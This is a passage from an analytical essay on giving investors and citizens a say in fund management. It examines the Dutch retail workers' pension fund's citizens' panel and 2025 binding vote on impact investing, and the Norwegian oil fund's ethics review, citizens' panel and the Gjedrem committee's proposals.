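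An assembly would be cheap for a large fund. Hart and colleagues estimate that an assembly held in person over two weekends would cost about $1.1 million. Vanguard's S&P 500 funds hold $1.2 trillion, so the cost would be just under one cent for every $10,000 invested. They put it at one seven-thousandth of a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent), but their figures work out at about one hundredth of a basis point. American law could be a bigger obstacle for workplace pensions. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the "benefits" trustees must pursue are financial, though Hart and colleagues cite a legal scholar who considers that ruling irrelevant to the trustees' duty of loyalty.

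For a public fund the lottery would need one change: each citizen would get one ticket, whatever their wealth.

### Expertise, self-selection and capture

Critics of mini-publics say that people drawn at random lack the knowledge to decide. Hart and colleagues reply that an assembly would decide questions such as whether investors should accept a slightly lower return so that animals suffer less at slaughter, and that nobody would ask it to choose a hedging strategy. Economists can estimate the cost and biologists can describe the pain, but neither has special authority on whether reducing the pain is worth the cost. As evidence that ordinary people can make such decisions, Hart and colleagues cite a classic American study in which judges and juries agreed on 75 per cent of verdicts. The study suggests that jurors are competent, but a jury decides whether something happened, and there is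 no judge's verdict to compare with an assembly's view on animal welfare.

Hart and colleagues call self-selection the weakest point of the method. Poor people can't attend if doing so loses them money, so the fund should pay members properly and cover their expenses in advance. Very busy, wealthy people will often decline whatever the fee. Giving out tickets in proportion to wealth partly makes up for that, but a public fund with equal tickets would have no such correction. Motivation is a harder problem, since environmentalists will be especially keen to join an assembly on the environment. The paper proposes letting members set the agenda only after the draw. A fund also has contact details for all its investors, so it can survey them beforehand, match the assembly to the results and publish any remaining differences.

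Outsiders with a stake in the result could capture an assembly by bribing or pressuring its members, who face no election that could punish them for giving in. Hart and colleagues argue that the right comparison is with proxy advisers, whose recommendations about a company depend in part on whether it buys consulting from them. Assembly members could stay anonymous until their work was over and vote in secret. Most would have no expertise that a company could plausibly reward with a job later. They would also serve for one year and have no political career to finance.

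These protections work better against outsiders than against whoever runs the process, who can shape the result by choosing the question, speakers and facilitators. Hart and colleagues give most of those choices to the members, and a fund that copied the design without this feature would lose much of the protection.

### From 20,000 invitations to 49 recommendations

The Dutch pension fund for shop workers, Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, has come closest to trying all this. It manages about €30 billion for nearly 1.3 million current and former retail workers. Membership is compulsory, and members cannot move their money or choose their own investments. In *Investor Democracy*, Bauer, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when the fund combined a mini-public with a binding vote.

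The fund had already consulted its members in 2018, when it asked whether it should press more companies to improve on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and said it would carry out the result. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (2021) reported in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* that 67.9 per cent voted for the wider engagement and 10.8 per cent against. According to Cooper, van der Stoep and Bauer (2024), in *Deelnemersdialoog Report*, the board then increased its engagement, and a survey in 2020 found continued support. In 2024 the fund wanted members to write recommendations themselves, rather than only answer a question that somebody else had written.

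The fund invited 20,000 randomly chosen members and offered €360, travel costs and child care. Fewer than 1% (154) expressed interest. The Sortition Foundation, which runs such lotteries, selected 53 of them to match the membership or the Dutch population on age, sex, region, country of birth and similar characteristics. It also matched them on whether they thought protecting the environment should take priority over economic growth, and the panel's answers were almost identical to the national ones. On the first day 49 people came, and 43 completed the survey on the last day. The fund blamed the drop in numbers on a flu epidemic.

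Cooper and colleagues explain that the organisers set the numbers of current and former contributors on the panel partly by the average size of their pensions. Current contributors made up 62 per cent of the 53 people selected but about 21 per cent of members, while former contributors made up 26 per cent of the panel and about two thirds of members. This gives more seats to those with more at stake, much as a lottery with tickets allotted in proportion to wealth would.

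The panel met in Utrecht for three full days in February and March 2024 to consider what the fund should focus on in responsible investing. Many members knew little about the subject. In earlier focus groups, some shop workers had not known that the fund invested their contributions. The first day therefore covered how pensions work, what sustainable investing is and what it might cost. Members also discussed what they hoped the world would look like in 2034. Each then divided 25 points among 14 possible topics for the second day. Oil and gas scored highest by a wide margin, and the organisers invited speakers on the top seven topics.

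On the second day, each member attended four 20-minute sessions with speakers. One speaker came from Follow This, which files climate proposals at oil companies, and another from a body that promotes impact investing. A third, from the Dutch pension funds' federation, warned that a fund that cuts emissions much faster than the market does could lose a lot of money. The pension fund also explained its own policy and the dilemmas behind it. Members settled on eight priorities, including human rights, housing and financial return. On the third day, they drafted recommendations in small groups, revised them after comments from the other groups and voted on each one in private.

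They produced 49. Some concerned financial prudence, such as spreading investments widely and reducing risk as members approach retirement. Others would give a manager little help. For example, one was that the fund should maintain "a good balance between financial performance and sustainability", but the board had started with the question of how to balance the two.

The board had promised to accept each recommendation, reject it with an explanation, or refer it to the whole membership. It accepted several, including shifting investment towards companies with better records on labour rights, putting more pressure on companies over the environment, and investing in Dutch social housing. It referred the recommendation to expand impact investing, which here means lending to unlisted firms for projects with a stated social or environmental purpose as well as a financial return. Such loans may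 earn less and carry more risk, and the board did not want to impose that on 1.3 million people on the recommendation of 49.

### What three days changed

The researchers surveyed the panel on the first day and again at the end of the third.

| Answer (% of those who answered) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wants more sustainable investing | 23.8 | 62.8 |
| No opinion on the amount | 66.7 | 16.3 |
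| Expects it to lower pensions | 9.8 | 20.9 |
| Expects it to benefit the environment or society | 56.1 | 90.7 |
| Would accept a lower pension for it | 55.8 | 53.5 |
| – on principle, whatever the effect | 34.9 | 9.3 |
| – if it has a positive effect | 20.9 | 44.2 |

Support for more sustainable investing nearly tripled, but mainly because undecided people made up their minds. The percentages correspond to 10 supporters among 14 people with an opinion beforehand and 27 among 36 afterwards, so support among people with a view rose only from 71 to 75 per cent. After the days in Utrecht, the undecided seem to have split in about the same way as those who already had a view.

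The last two rows separate two kinds of moral reasoning. Non-consequentialists judge an action by a rule or duty. In the survey, these were the people who refused to invest in harmful companies whether or not refusing made any difference. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and would accept a lower pension if the investment had a direct positive effect. One panel member said in a discussion that they had not expected selling oil shares to also mean losing influence at Shell or BP. They now saw a case for keeping the shares and voting, though not at tobacco companies, where they saw the business itself as the problem. Bauer and colleagues think that people who know little about investing rely on simple rules, and reason about effects once they understand more. Members who reported larger gains in knowledge were more likely to shift toward reasoning about effects.

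Whether the change lasted is less clear than Bauer and colleagues suggest. They call it durable based on a follow-up survey more than a year later, which 30 of the 43 participants completed. At the end of the third day, 15 of those 30 had given the consequentialist answer and 4 the non-consequentialist one. In the follow-up, 11 gave each answer. The follow-up asked about impact investing specifically, which may explain part of the movement, but on these figures most of the shift had disappeared. Support for expanding impact investing held up better, falling from 22 of the 30 to 20.

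Bauer and colleagues also report that deliberation did not change "how much" return members would sacrifice, but their question could not measure that. It asked whether people minded a possible reduction in their pension without saying how large, so someone willing to give up €1 a month and someone willing to give up €100 could tick the same box. The number willing to accept some reduction was stable, at 24 before and 23 after, but the published significance test implies that nine people changed sides, five in one direction and four in the other. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real shift of ten percentage points either way.

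The study of the panel also had no control group of similar people who answered the same surveys without attending. Some of the apparent effect of deliberation may come from taking a survey twice, or from wanting to please a host who had provided three days of lectures. The 101 volunteers not selected in the lottery would have made a good comparison group, and surveying them would have cost little. To keep the panel balanced, the organisers used independent moderators and an academic advisory group that helped choose speakers. But Rob Bauer, who helped run the project and later co-wrote the study, gave one of the introductory lectures.

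### A utility function without numbers

To explain why members' choices might change, Bauer and colleagues wrote down a utility function, a formula that scores how much a person likes each possible outcome. It combines a "value" part, V, which is about money, with a "values" part, W, which is about the world. A member chooses s, the share of the fund's risky investments that should be sustainable, to make the following as large as possible:

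U(s) = E{ [ (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × V^((ρ − 1)/ρ) + α^(1/ρ) × W^((ρ − 1)/ρ) ]^(ρ/(ρ − 1)) }

where V = Rc + s × ΔR and W = Ic + s × [(1 − η) + η × ΔI].

- Rc is the return on conventional investments, and ΔR is the difference that sustainable ones make. If they earn less, ΔR is negative and V falls as s rises.
- Ic is the social and environmental impact of conventional investments, and ΔI is the extra impact of sustainable ones.
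- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the member puts on W. Someone with an α of 0 cares only about money.
- η, also between 0 and 1, measures sensitivity to results. At 1, W rises only if sustainable investments have a real impact. At 0, W rises with s regardless, because the member values the act of investing cleanly.
- ρ sets how easily more of one part makes up for less of the other. When it is low, members want some of both and dislike extremes.
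- E stands for the expected value, since nobody knows the returns or the impact in advance.

In these terms, the panel's answers suggest that α stayed roughly the same and η rose, at least for a time. Bauer and colleagues call the function illustrative and say they "will not calibrate utility" with it. They did not estimate α, η or ρ for anyone.

An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. As ρ approaches 1, the formula simplifies to V^(1 − α) × W^α. Suppose a member expects a pension of 100 from conventional investments and 95 from wholly sustainable ones, so that Rc is 100 and ΔR is −5. Suppose also that Ic is 1, ΔI is 0.2, and the member cares only about results (η = 1). The best sustainable share is then s = 25α − 5, within the limits of 0 and 1. A member with an α of 0.20 wants no sustainable investments, one with 0.22 wants half, and one with 0.24 wants only sustainable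 investments. A member who acts on principle (η = 0) and has an α of 0.22 wants the whole portfolio to be sustainable, even if that does no good.

A survey with five possible answers is too coarse to distinguish an α of 0.20 from one of 0.24. The result also depends on the unit used to measure impact, and no agreed unit covers both clean air and social housing. Bauer and colleagues add that a vote on everyone's money could change the result again, since each voter bears only a small part of the loss, as in Hart and Zingales's Costco example. An AI manager given this formula as its objective would have to fill in the numbers itself.

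### The binding vote of 2025

The panel formally recommended raising impact investing from 1 per cent of the fund to 10 per cent. The recommendation passed with 52.4 per cent, which fits 22 votes out of 42, so two changed votes would have defeated it. In a survey the same day that mentioned no figure, 34 of 43 had wanted to expand impact investing, so support was about a third lower when the question included an amount.

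The board considered 10 per cent too much and capped the offer at 5. Between 14 May and 4 June 2025 it asked all members to choose between stopping impact investing (0 per cent), keeping it unchanged (1 per cent) and expanding it to between 2 and 5 per cent. It promised to carry out whichever option got the most votes. In the survey, it told members that impact investments might earn less and carry more risk, which could affect their pensions.

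The fund emailed about 220,000 members with a working address, and about 6 per cent responded. Including a few hundred newsletter readers, 13,691 people took part, according to the results tables. (The abstract gives 13,619, perhaps because two digits were swapped.) That is about 1 per cent of the membership, compared with roughly 2 per cent of eligible investors who use Vanguard's voting choice. The voters were on average 17 years older than other members, and more than half were retired, against 13 per cent of the membership. The fund had expected an unrepresentative turnout. Before the vote, its board approved a method for adjusting the result by age, sex, income and membership status, and the researchers registered it publicly.

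| % of voters | Stop (0%) | Keep (1%) | Expand (2–5%) | No opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as cast | 13.2 | 36.7 | 33.7 | 16.4 | 100 |
| Adjusted to the membership | 13.2 | 31.3 | 41.5 | 14.0 | 100 |
| Published, without "no opinion" | 15.6 | 38.6 | 47.9 | – | 102.1 |
| Recalculated from the adjusted row | 15.3 | 36.4 | 48.3 | – | 100 |

The shares that Bauer and colleagues publish most prominently, 47.9, 38.6 and 15.6 per cent, add up to 102.1 per cent. Dividing the adjusted figures by the 86 per cent of voters who had an opinion gives about 48, 36 and 15 per cent, a small correction that does not change the order.

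More members voted to keep impact investing unchanged than to expand it, and expansion won only after the researchers reweighted the votes. Most of the difference between the raw and reweighted results comes from age, since support fell by about half a percentage point with each additional year. Retired people's share of the votes was roughly four times their share of the membership, so some correction was reasonable, and the board had settled the method before anyone voted. But the reweighting assumes that the young members who ignored the email would have voted like the few who answered it. Those who answered may well have liked impact investing more than those who didn't.

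The result also depended on the counting rule. Bauer and colleagues chose plurality, under which the most popular option wins even without a majority, partly because the three options lie on a single scale from less to more impact investing. Somebody who wants to stop impact investing would therefore presumably prefer keeping it at 1 per cent to expanding it. If so, in a straight contest between keeping and expanding, the 13.2 per cent who voted to stop would have joined the 31.3 per cent who voted to keep, and expansion would have lost by 44.5 to 41.5 per cent. The abstract correctly claims that a clear majority "favors expansion over stopping", but nobody was likely to choose between only those two options.

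### What the panel's advice did to the vote

Bauer and colleagues built an experiment into the ballot. They planned to tell 40 per cent of voters nothing about the panel. The rest would see that 85 per cent of a representative group of fellow members wanted more impact investing, along with that group's expectations about return and impact. Half of those who saw the figures read that they came from a three-day panel with experts. The other half read that they came from a 15-minute survey, which was also true because the panel had filled one in.

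Among voters who were shown nothing, 36.9 per cent chose expansion. Learning about the panel raised support by 8.6 points, and seeing the same figures without mention of the panel raised it by 7.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People followed their peers, and whether those peers had spent three days on the question made little or no detectable difference. This is the study's most discouraging result for anyone who hopes that a mini-public will earn special trust from owners who did not take part.

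The 85 per cent was also a generous choice of figure, because it left out three panel members who had no opinion and came from the survey that mentioned no amount. Voters who had read that 52.4 per cent of the panel backed a definite increase might have reacted differently. In all, the information added about 4.6 points to the adjusted vote for expansion. Even if all those points had come from "keep unchanged", expansion would still have led among the uninformed, but only by about a point.

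Bauer and colleagues conclude that panels can reduce polarisation, because support rose on both the left and the right. In the control group, 51.4 per cent of left-wing voters and 26.8 per cent of right-wing voters chose expansion. News of the panel added 10.8 points on the left and 7.0 on the right. The gain on the right was proportionally larger, but the gap between the two sides grew. Still, the news did not cause a backlash, which sometimes happens when people receive information on divisive subjects that they disagree with.

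The same survey offers some evidence on self-selection. About 30 per cent of the voters said they would accept a lower pension for impact investing, on principle or for its effects. Of the 30 panel members who came back a year later and answered the same question, 22 said so. Deliberation probably doesn't explain the gap, because more than half the panel had been willing to accept a lower pension before the first lecture. Age may explain some of it. People who gave up three working days to discuss responsible investing probably also cared about it more than the 19,846 who never replied, even those of the same age, sex and postcode. The organisers announced the subject in advance, which Hart and colleagues advise against, and matched the panel on only one question about attitudes.

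### What the voters authorised

The June 2026 abstract of *Investor Democracy* says that impact investments will increase "from 300 million to 1.2 billion euros". These figures are the range of the increase, not the starting and finishing amounts, as shown by the body of the paper and by the abstract that Bauer and colleagues wrote for an earlier version. The fund had about €30 billion, with 1 per cent, or €300 million, already in impact investments. Expanding that share to between 2 and 5 per cent means a total of €600 million to €1.5 billion, an increase of €300 million to €1.2 billion.

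The top of that range is four times the bottom. The board offered a range because impact investments come in large, irregular amounts, which makes an exact percentage hard to hit. That justifies some leeway, but hardly this much. A member who wanted 2 per cent and one who wanted 5 cast the same vote, and the board will decide between them.

The vote also did not establish how large a loss members would accept before they wanted the board to stop expanding impact investments. Members learned that returns might be lower, and that the largest amount on offer corresponded to about €15 of a typical monthly contribution of €375. The fund would still invest that €15, so the loss would be only a fraction of it. If impact investments earned one percentage point less a year than the investments they replaced, the expansion would cost the fund between €3 million and €12 million annually. If they earned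 four points less, it would cost between €12 million and €48 million. Only 30 per cent of voters expected any loss to their pensions, and 42 per cent had no opinion.

Human trustees can work with a mandate like this because they know members wanted noticeably more impact investing and were nervous about their pensions. A manager that tried only to maximise return within the same limits would buy the safest loans that met the definition of impact investing and stop at 2 per cent.

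## Norway's oil fund, its citizens' panel and the 2026 ethics review

Unlike the Dutch shop workers, Norwegians don't get a ballot about their fund. The oil fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, held 21,268 billion kroner at the end of 2025, which is roughly $2 trillion, or about 3.8 million kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Parliament and the finance ministry decide what it is for. They have turned the objective's risk requirements into numbers that almost any manager could follow, but doing the same for ethics has proved much harder.

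### How "acceptable risk" became 70 per cent

The fund's objective is the highest possible return after costs, given an acceptable level of risk. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance defines "acceptable" by setting a benchmark, a list of thousands of shares and bonds in fixed proportions, with 70 per cent in shares. Shares earn more on average than bonds but can fall much further. Parliament endorses the 70 per cent, and the ministry takes this as parliament's statement of how much risk it accepts.

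Suppose shares lose 40 per cent of their value while bonds hold steady. With 70 per cent of its money in shares, the fund would lose 28 per cent, or about 6,000 billion kroner. With 60 per cent in shares, the proportion in a much smaller sister fund, it would lose 24 per cent. Shares would then make up only 58 per cent of the fund (42 of every 72 kroner left). Norges Bank, the central bank, would have to buy shares, which few people would want to do in the middle of a crash, because rules set in advance require it to restore the balance whenever the proportions drift past a set threshold.

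Norges Bank may depart from the benchmark within limits, but it stays close to it. The ministry attributes about 97 per cent of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the benchmark. Over the past 20 years the Bank has beaten the benchmark by an average of 0.12 percentage points a year, though it fell short by 0.28 points in 2025. The choice of benchmark has therefore mattered far more than the Bank's choice of investments. An outsider can also check the Bank's results against the benchmark. For this part of the objective, replacing the Bank's staff with an AI system would probably make little difference.

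Citizens have only an indirect say in the fund's 70 per cent equity share. Experts advise on it, the ministry sets it and parliament endorses it. The ministry considers broad support for this level of risk important for keeping to the strategy in bad times, but the support it describes comes from successive governments and parliaments. That support doesn't show how large a loss the public would tolerate, which would be better to learn before a crash.

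### Where the ethical exclusions sit

The benchmark contains no ethical criteria. The ministry writes separate guidelines for identifying companies whose products or conduct are unacceptable, and the fund may not invest in companies excluded under them. A five-member Council on Ethics investigates companies. Until November 2025, it recommended exclusions to Norges Bank, which made the decisions.

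The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) sets out the present criteria. Some concern products: nuclear weapons and several other kinds of weapon, tobacco, recreational cannabis, and coal above certain limits. Others concern conduct, such as serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage and gross corruption.

The coal criterion is almost entirely numerical. It covers mining companies and power producers that get 30 per cent or more of their income from coal used for energy, base 30 per cent or more of their operations on it, mine more than 20 million tonnes a year, or can generate more than 10,000 megawatts from it. A power company with 12,000 megawatts of coal plants exceeds the last limit even if coal is only a tenth of its business. Anyone could check these figures in a company's annual report. The climate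 criterion covers companies whose greenhouse gas emissions are "unacceptable" and sets no threshold.

Norway introduced the coal and climate criteria in 2016. According to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026), the fund has since excluded more than 70 companies under the coal criterion and four, all Canadian, under the climate criterion. The criteria's wording may not explain the whole difference, because the coal criterion had probably already removed some of the worst emitters. Even so, a manager could apply the coal criterion immediately, whereas somebody would have to decide what is acceptable before the climate criterion could be applied.

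In 2021 a unanimous parliament affirmed that the fund had two "equally important" ethical objectives, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). These were to earn returns for current and future generations and to avoid investing in companies that cause or contribute to serious ethical violations. Neither objective specifies how much return the fund should give up for ethics, so calling them equal doesn't settle whether a manager should exclude a very profitable company when doing so would noticeably reduce the return.

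### The Future Panel of 2025

The Future Panel (Framtidspanelet), a citizens' assembly of 56 Norwegians, considered that trade-off in 2025, among many other issues. It was the first national citizens' assembly in Norway commissioned by civil society organisations. The seven organisations were Save the Children, Norwegian Church Aid, Caritas, WWF, the Norwegian Children and Youth Council, the environmental organisation Future in Our Hands, and Langsikt, a think tank for long-term policy. The panel's members mirrored the population in age, sex, education, region and political position. They met several times between January and May to hear experts, discuss and write recommendations.

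*The Citizens Assembly for Norways Future* (2025), the English version of the Future Assembly's report, states the question the panel had to answer, which was how Norway could use its wealth "to the benefit of the world, ourselves and future generations". The organisers undertook not to run the panel or choose its information, but they wrote the question. Several of them work on poverty abroad or on nature, and the wording presupposes that the money should benefit the world. A panel asked whether the fund should pursue anything besides return might have started without that assumption.

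A proposal needed more than 75 per cent support to become a recommendation, or at least 43 votes if all 56 members took part. Nineteen proposals passed. Four of these concerned the oil fund directly, including one to put "a specific percentage" of it (the figure was not given) into sustainable investments in developing countries, "where we accept higher risk and lower returns".

The missing number greatly affects the cost. One per cent of the fund is about 213 billion kroner. If that money earned two percentage points less a year than the rest, the cost would be about 4.3 billion kroner a year. At 10 per cent of the fund, it would be 43 billion. The Dutch panel's proposal on impact investing named a figure and won 52.4 per cent support, which would have fallen well short of the Norwegian threshold. A high threshold may therefore encourage members to leave out the figure a manager needs, because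 any particular number will lose some votes.

The panel's members wrote that "several" of them wanted more ethical investments even if short-term returns were lower. They listed whether to use oil money for the highest possible return or for a better world as a question they could not answer. Under the heading of the oil fund, they also asked who should decide how much return to give up.

The panel also asked parliament to earmark the fund's contribution to the state budget for purposes such as education, health, research and renewable energy, and not to spend it on administration. This recommendation concerns how Norway spends the return rather than how it invests the capital. It might change little, since a government that already spends more than that sum on schools and hospitals could comply by relabelling the money. The panel also wanted clearer rules on using the fund in wars, natural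 disasters and pandemics. Only its recommendation on renewable energy included a figure, calling for a rapid increase to what the members described as the target of 2 per cent, or about 425 billion kroner.

The organisers promised to reply to the panel's recommendations in writing within a month, present them at a seminar in parliament, hold at least three public events, and report after a year on what the recommendations had led to. In the Dutch case, the board that made the promises also ran the fund, but the Norwegian organisers had no authority to adopt the recommendations and could only lobby the people who did. The panel's wish for a lower-return portion of the fund has not become policy, and the government's white paper of March 2026 left the objective unchanged.

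### The suspension of November 2025

A few months after the panel finished, the fund's exclusions came under political pressure in the opposite direction. In August 2025 Norges Bank excluded Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery. The Council on Ethics had concluded that the company was selling bulldozers to the American government knowing that they would go to the Israeli army, which used many of them to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the same reasoning would force the fund out of the large technology companies, since they also supply Israel's military. The United States accounts for slightly more than half of the fund's benchmark.

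On 23 October Stoltenberg told parliament that the ethical framework needed a review, and parliament voted for one on 4 November. Three days later the ministry appointed a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, and replaced the guidelines with interim ones. ICAN Norge, the Norwegian branch of the campaign against nuclear weapons, objects in its timeline *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that parliament paused the Council's work without the usual committee stage.

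The interim guidelines keep the ethical criteria for excluding companies, but the Council can no longer recommend an exclusion and Norges Bank can no longer make one. The Council still looks for companies that meet the criteria and tells the Bank, which can raise the matter with the company, vote at its meetings or sell its shares if the ordinary mandate allows. The Bank can still revoke old exclusions on the Council's advice, so the list of excluded companies can only get shorter until new rules are in place.

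The guidelines also let the ministry amend them at any time, a clear rule that allows very quick revision. The ministry justified using it by citing Norway's most serious security situation since the Second World War and the increasing difficulty of separating civilian from military technology. Citizens could comment later, through written submissions invited on the committee's website, Regjeringen's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). But people who write to a government committee are self-selected, without the correction that drawing lots provides.

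### Twelve citizens and a secret ballot

In *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral* ("From expert ethics to popular morality"), Sigve Tjøtta (2026), an economist at the University of Bergen, proposes a far more radical way to involve the public. He would delete all the exclusion criteria. Norges Bank would propose a company for exclusion, and a jury of twelve people drawn by lot from the population would decide, with ten votes needed to exclude. The jurors would vote in secret and give no reasons, and each company would get a new jury. The paper is number 02/26 in his department's series, and the committee made it available on its website.

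The fund's ethical rules go back to a government committee, led by the law professor Hans Petter Graver, that asked in 2003 whether owning shares in a company makes the owner complicit in what the company does. The committee took it as settled that someone who holds the door open for a bank robber shares the guilt, even if the robber could have left without help. Buying shares is also voluntary, and the buyer hopes to profit. The committee concluded that owning shares in a company that can be expected to act in a grossly unethical way may count as complicity.

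This method of resolving a new case by comparing it with a familiar one is called casuistry. Tjøtta thinks it can justify almost any conclusion, a charge that the mathematician Blaise Pascal made against Jesuit casuists in the 1650s. The two cases here differ because the robbery has already happened, while the company's offence lies in the future. Even the doorman's guilt depends on details, such as whether the robbers threatened him. And if holding the door is wrong, so is buying the stolen goods, yet the Norwegian state buys from companies that its fund may not own. The fund excluded Lockheed Martin in 2013 and BAE Systems in 2018 for their work on nuclear weapons. Norway has bought 52 F-35 fighter jets from Lockheed Martin, and in 2025 it agreed to buy frigates from BAE for an estimated 135 billion kroner. Graver's committee saw no inconsistency in this, because a state buys weapons to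 defend itself and an investor owns weapons companies for profit.

Tjøtta turns to Adam Smith instead of casuistry. Smith held that people sense right and wrong from experience and find their reasons afterwards, if at all. Tjøtta compares this to liking a book without being able to explain why. If moral judgement works like that, written criteria will always miss something, and experts who are good at giving reasons have no special claim to decide. He also argues that a fund keeps the public's trust when its decisions roughly match people's moral sense, and that a group chosen by lottery reflects that sense better than a council of people with doctorates.

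The coal exclusions of 2016 show the strengths and weaknesses of Tjøtta's case. Norges Bank excluded about 50 companies in a six-page document that, by his count, averages 17 words per company. He calls this, in today's terms, AI-generated ethics, because somebody feeds in the criteria and gets back a list. He means this as a criticism, but a fund that wants to delegate its objective needs a rule that produces the same list whoever applies it.

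Exxaro, a South African mining company on the list, illustrates the rule's drawback. Black South Africans took over its assets in 2006 under a policy meant to repair the economic exclusion of apartheid, and they hold at least 30 per cent of it, directly or through companies they own. Most of its coal goes to the state electricity company, which also powers the Norwegian embassy in Pretoria. The company's history was irrelevant under the guidelines, but a jury could have considered it.

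But a jury of twelve would also decide partly by luck. If jurors voted independently and p were the share of the population in favour of excluding a company, the chance of at least ten votes out of twelve would be

66p¹⁰(1 − p)² + 12p¹¹(1 − p) + p¹².

| Norwegians in favour of excluding the company | Chance that the jury excludes it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 80% | 56% |
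| 90% | 89% |

If 80 per cent of Norwegians would exclude each of two companies, juries would reach different verdicts on them about half the time. Jury discussion would change these figures, perhaps by a lot, but Tjøtta offers no evidence on the direction. He wants exclusion to be difficult because he thinks wrongful exclusions damage trust in the fund. He also expects that having to persuade a jury would make Norges Bank prepare its cases properly and bring fewer of them. Like the 60 per cent threshold for investor assemblies, his proposal treats keeping the shares as the neutral choice.

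The ban on reasons also creates a practical problem. At present the Council checks whether the grounds for an old exclusion still exist, so a company that sells its coal mines can return to the fund. If a jury never stated its grounds, nobody could tell when they had stopped applying. The company wouldn't know what to change, and managers couldn't use the verdict as a guide to later cases. Jurors would also see only the companies that Norges Bank chose to put before them, so the Bank could prevent exclusions by putting no companies forward.

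The Gjedrem committee did not adopt Tjøtta's idea. It proposed keeping the expert Council and giving more power to Norges Bank, which is close to the opposite of what Tjøtta wanted. The economist Alexander Cappelen, one of the committee's nine members, wrote the ethical background paper for the 2003 committee whose reasoning Tjøtta attacks.

### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

The committee delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), where Cappelen works, summarises the two obligations the committee wants the fund to have. As a responsible financial investor, the fund should contribute to the welfare of present and future generations. It should also "seek to avoid" companies that pose an unacceptable risk of contributing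 to, or being responsible for, serious ethical breaches.

The wording is softer than in 2021, when the ministry said the ethical objective was to ensure that the fund was not invested in such companies. Tveitdal reports that the committee also wants financial considerations to outweigh ethical ones in some cases, because extensive exclusions could narrow the fund's choices and reduce its long-term return. This seems to allow Norges Bank to exclude a small company but keep a giant one that did the same thing, since excluding the giant would cost the fund more. The committee gives no figure for how large that cost must be, leaving the decision to the Bank.

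Under the proposal, Norges Bank would normally use its influence as an owner to try to change a company's behaviour before excluding it. The Council would remain independent and keep assessing the risk of ethical breaches, but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The Bank would choose between engagement, exclusion and other measures. It would also prepare for wars by rehearsing different scenarios, and would continue to publish the names of excluded companies and its reasons for excluding them.

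Engagement lets the fund keep its vote at the company, but outsiders would find it harder to check than exclusion. A list of exclusions is public and definite, whereas talks with a board can go on for years, and the Bank itself would judge whether they were working.

The most controversial change would let the fund invest in nuclear weapons producers based in countries that are both recognised nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and allied with Norway, namely the United States, Britain and France. The fund would still avoid all other producers of nuclear weapons. The rule is precise enough that a manager could apply it with a list of treaty members and a list of allies, without deciding whether a particular missile was defensive. People disagreed about which producers the fund should exclude.

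According to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026), Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a "paradox" that a NATO member's pension fund could not invest in the companies that make the alliance's deterrent credible. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party welcomed the change, and the Conservatives called the report "a good starting point". The Greens' Oda Indgaard called the nuclear proposal "completely crazy", and the Liberals found it "enormously problematic". The Socialist Left Party's leader, Kirsti Bergstø, said that pausing the Council had been a mistake. The left-wing Reds were also critical, according to Wergeland and Lydersen's *Kraftige reaksjoner på oljefond-råd* (2026). Stoltenberg's own Labour Party was divided, with its youth leader among the opponents.

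The Red Cross called the nuclear proposal a deadly dangerous signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). In *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain*, Amnesty International objects mainly to the new division of power. It argues that the changes could weaken independent scrutiny of human rights and reduce transparency, and would be the most serious setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in 20 years.

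The government will hold a public consultation and then put its own proposal to parliament. Stoltenberg has told the trade union confederation LO that the new framework, due from 2027, will be based on the United Nations and OECD standards for responsible business (LO, 2026). Labour governs without a majority and needs the Greens and the Socialist Left, which both oppose the nuclear exception, to pass its budget. Their bargaining power may well influence the fund's ethics rules more than the views citizens have expressed in panels and polls.

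### What the polls asked

Cedar News' *Skyter ned atom-forslag* (2026) reported in November that a clear majority rejected the committee's nuclear proposal in a survey by the firm Opinion. A government could act directly on that result because the survey question was about a specific change, but the result would not help a manager decide about anything else.

Campaigners have given more attention to a broader finding by another firm, Respons Analyse, that 73 per cent of Norwegians preferred somewhat lower returns to human rights abuses. The aid organisation Norsk Folkehjelp (Norwegian People's Aid) cited it in a speech against the fund's investments linked to Israel's occupation, saying that 73 per cent would rather the fund earned "litt mindre" (a little less) if that contributed to a better result.

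The condition in that sentence assumes that selling shares helps prevent abuses, a point on which the two sides in the ethics debate disagree. Selling may contribute nothing if another investor buys the shares and the company carries on as before. A respondent who would pay to prevent abuses but doubts that selling shares prevents any has no good way to say so. The answer also doesn't separate people who want to prevent abuses from people who simply don't want to profit from them, a distinction that mattered a great deal in the Dutch panel.

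"A little less" is also as vague as the Future Panel's "specific percentage". If the return fell by a tenth of a percentage point, the fund would earn about 21 billion kroner less each year, or 3,800 kroner per Norwegian. If it fell by a full point, a third of the 3 per cent real return that the government expects over time, the loss would be 213 billion kroner a year, or 38,000 per Norwegian. Respondents could have considered either loss "a little". The loss would reduce future state budgets rather than anyone's bank balance, which may make it easier to agree to. A respondent thinking of one tax bill may also have had a very different sum in mind from one thinking of the fund's total.

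## Referendums on public funds in Switzerland and Alaska

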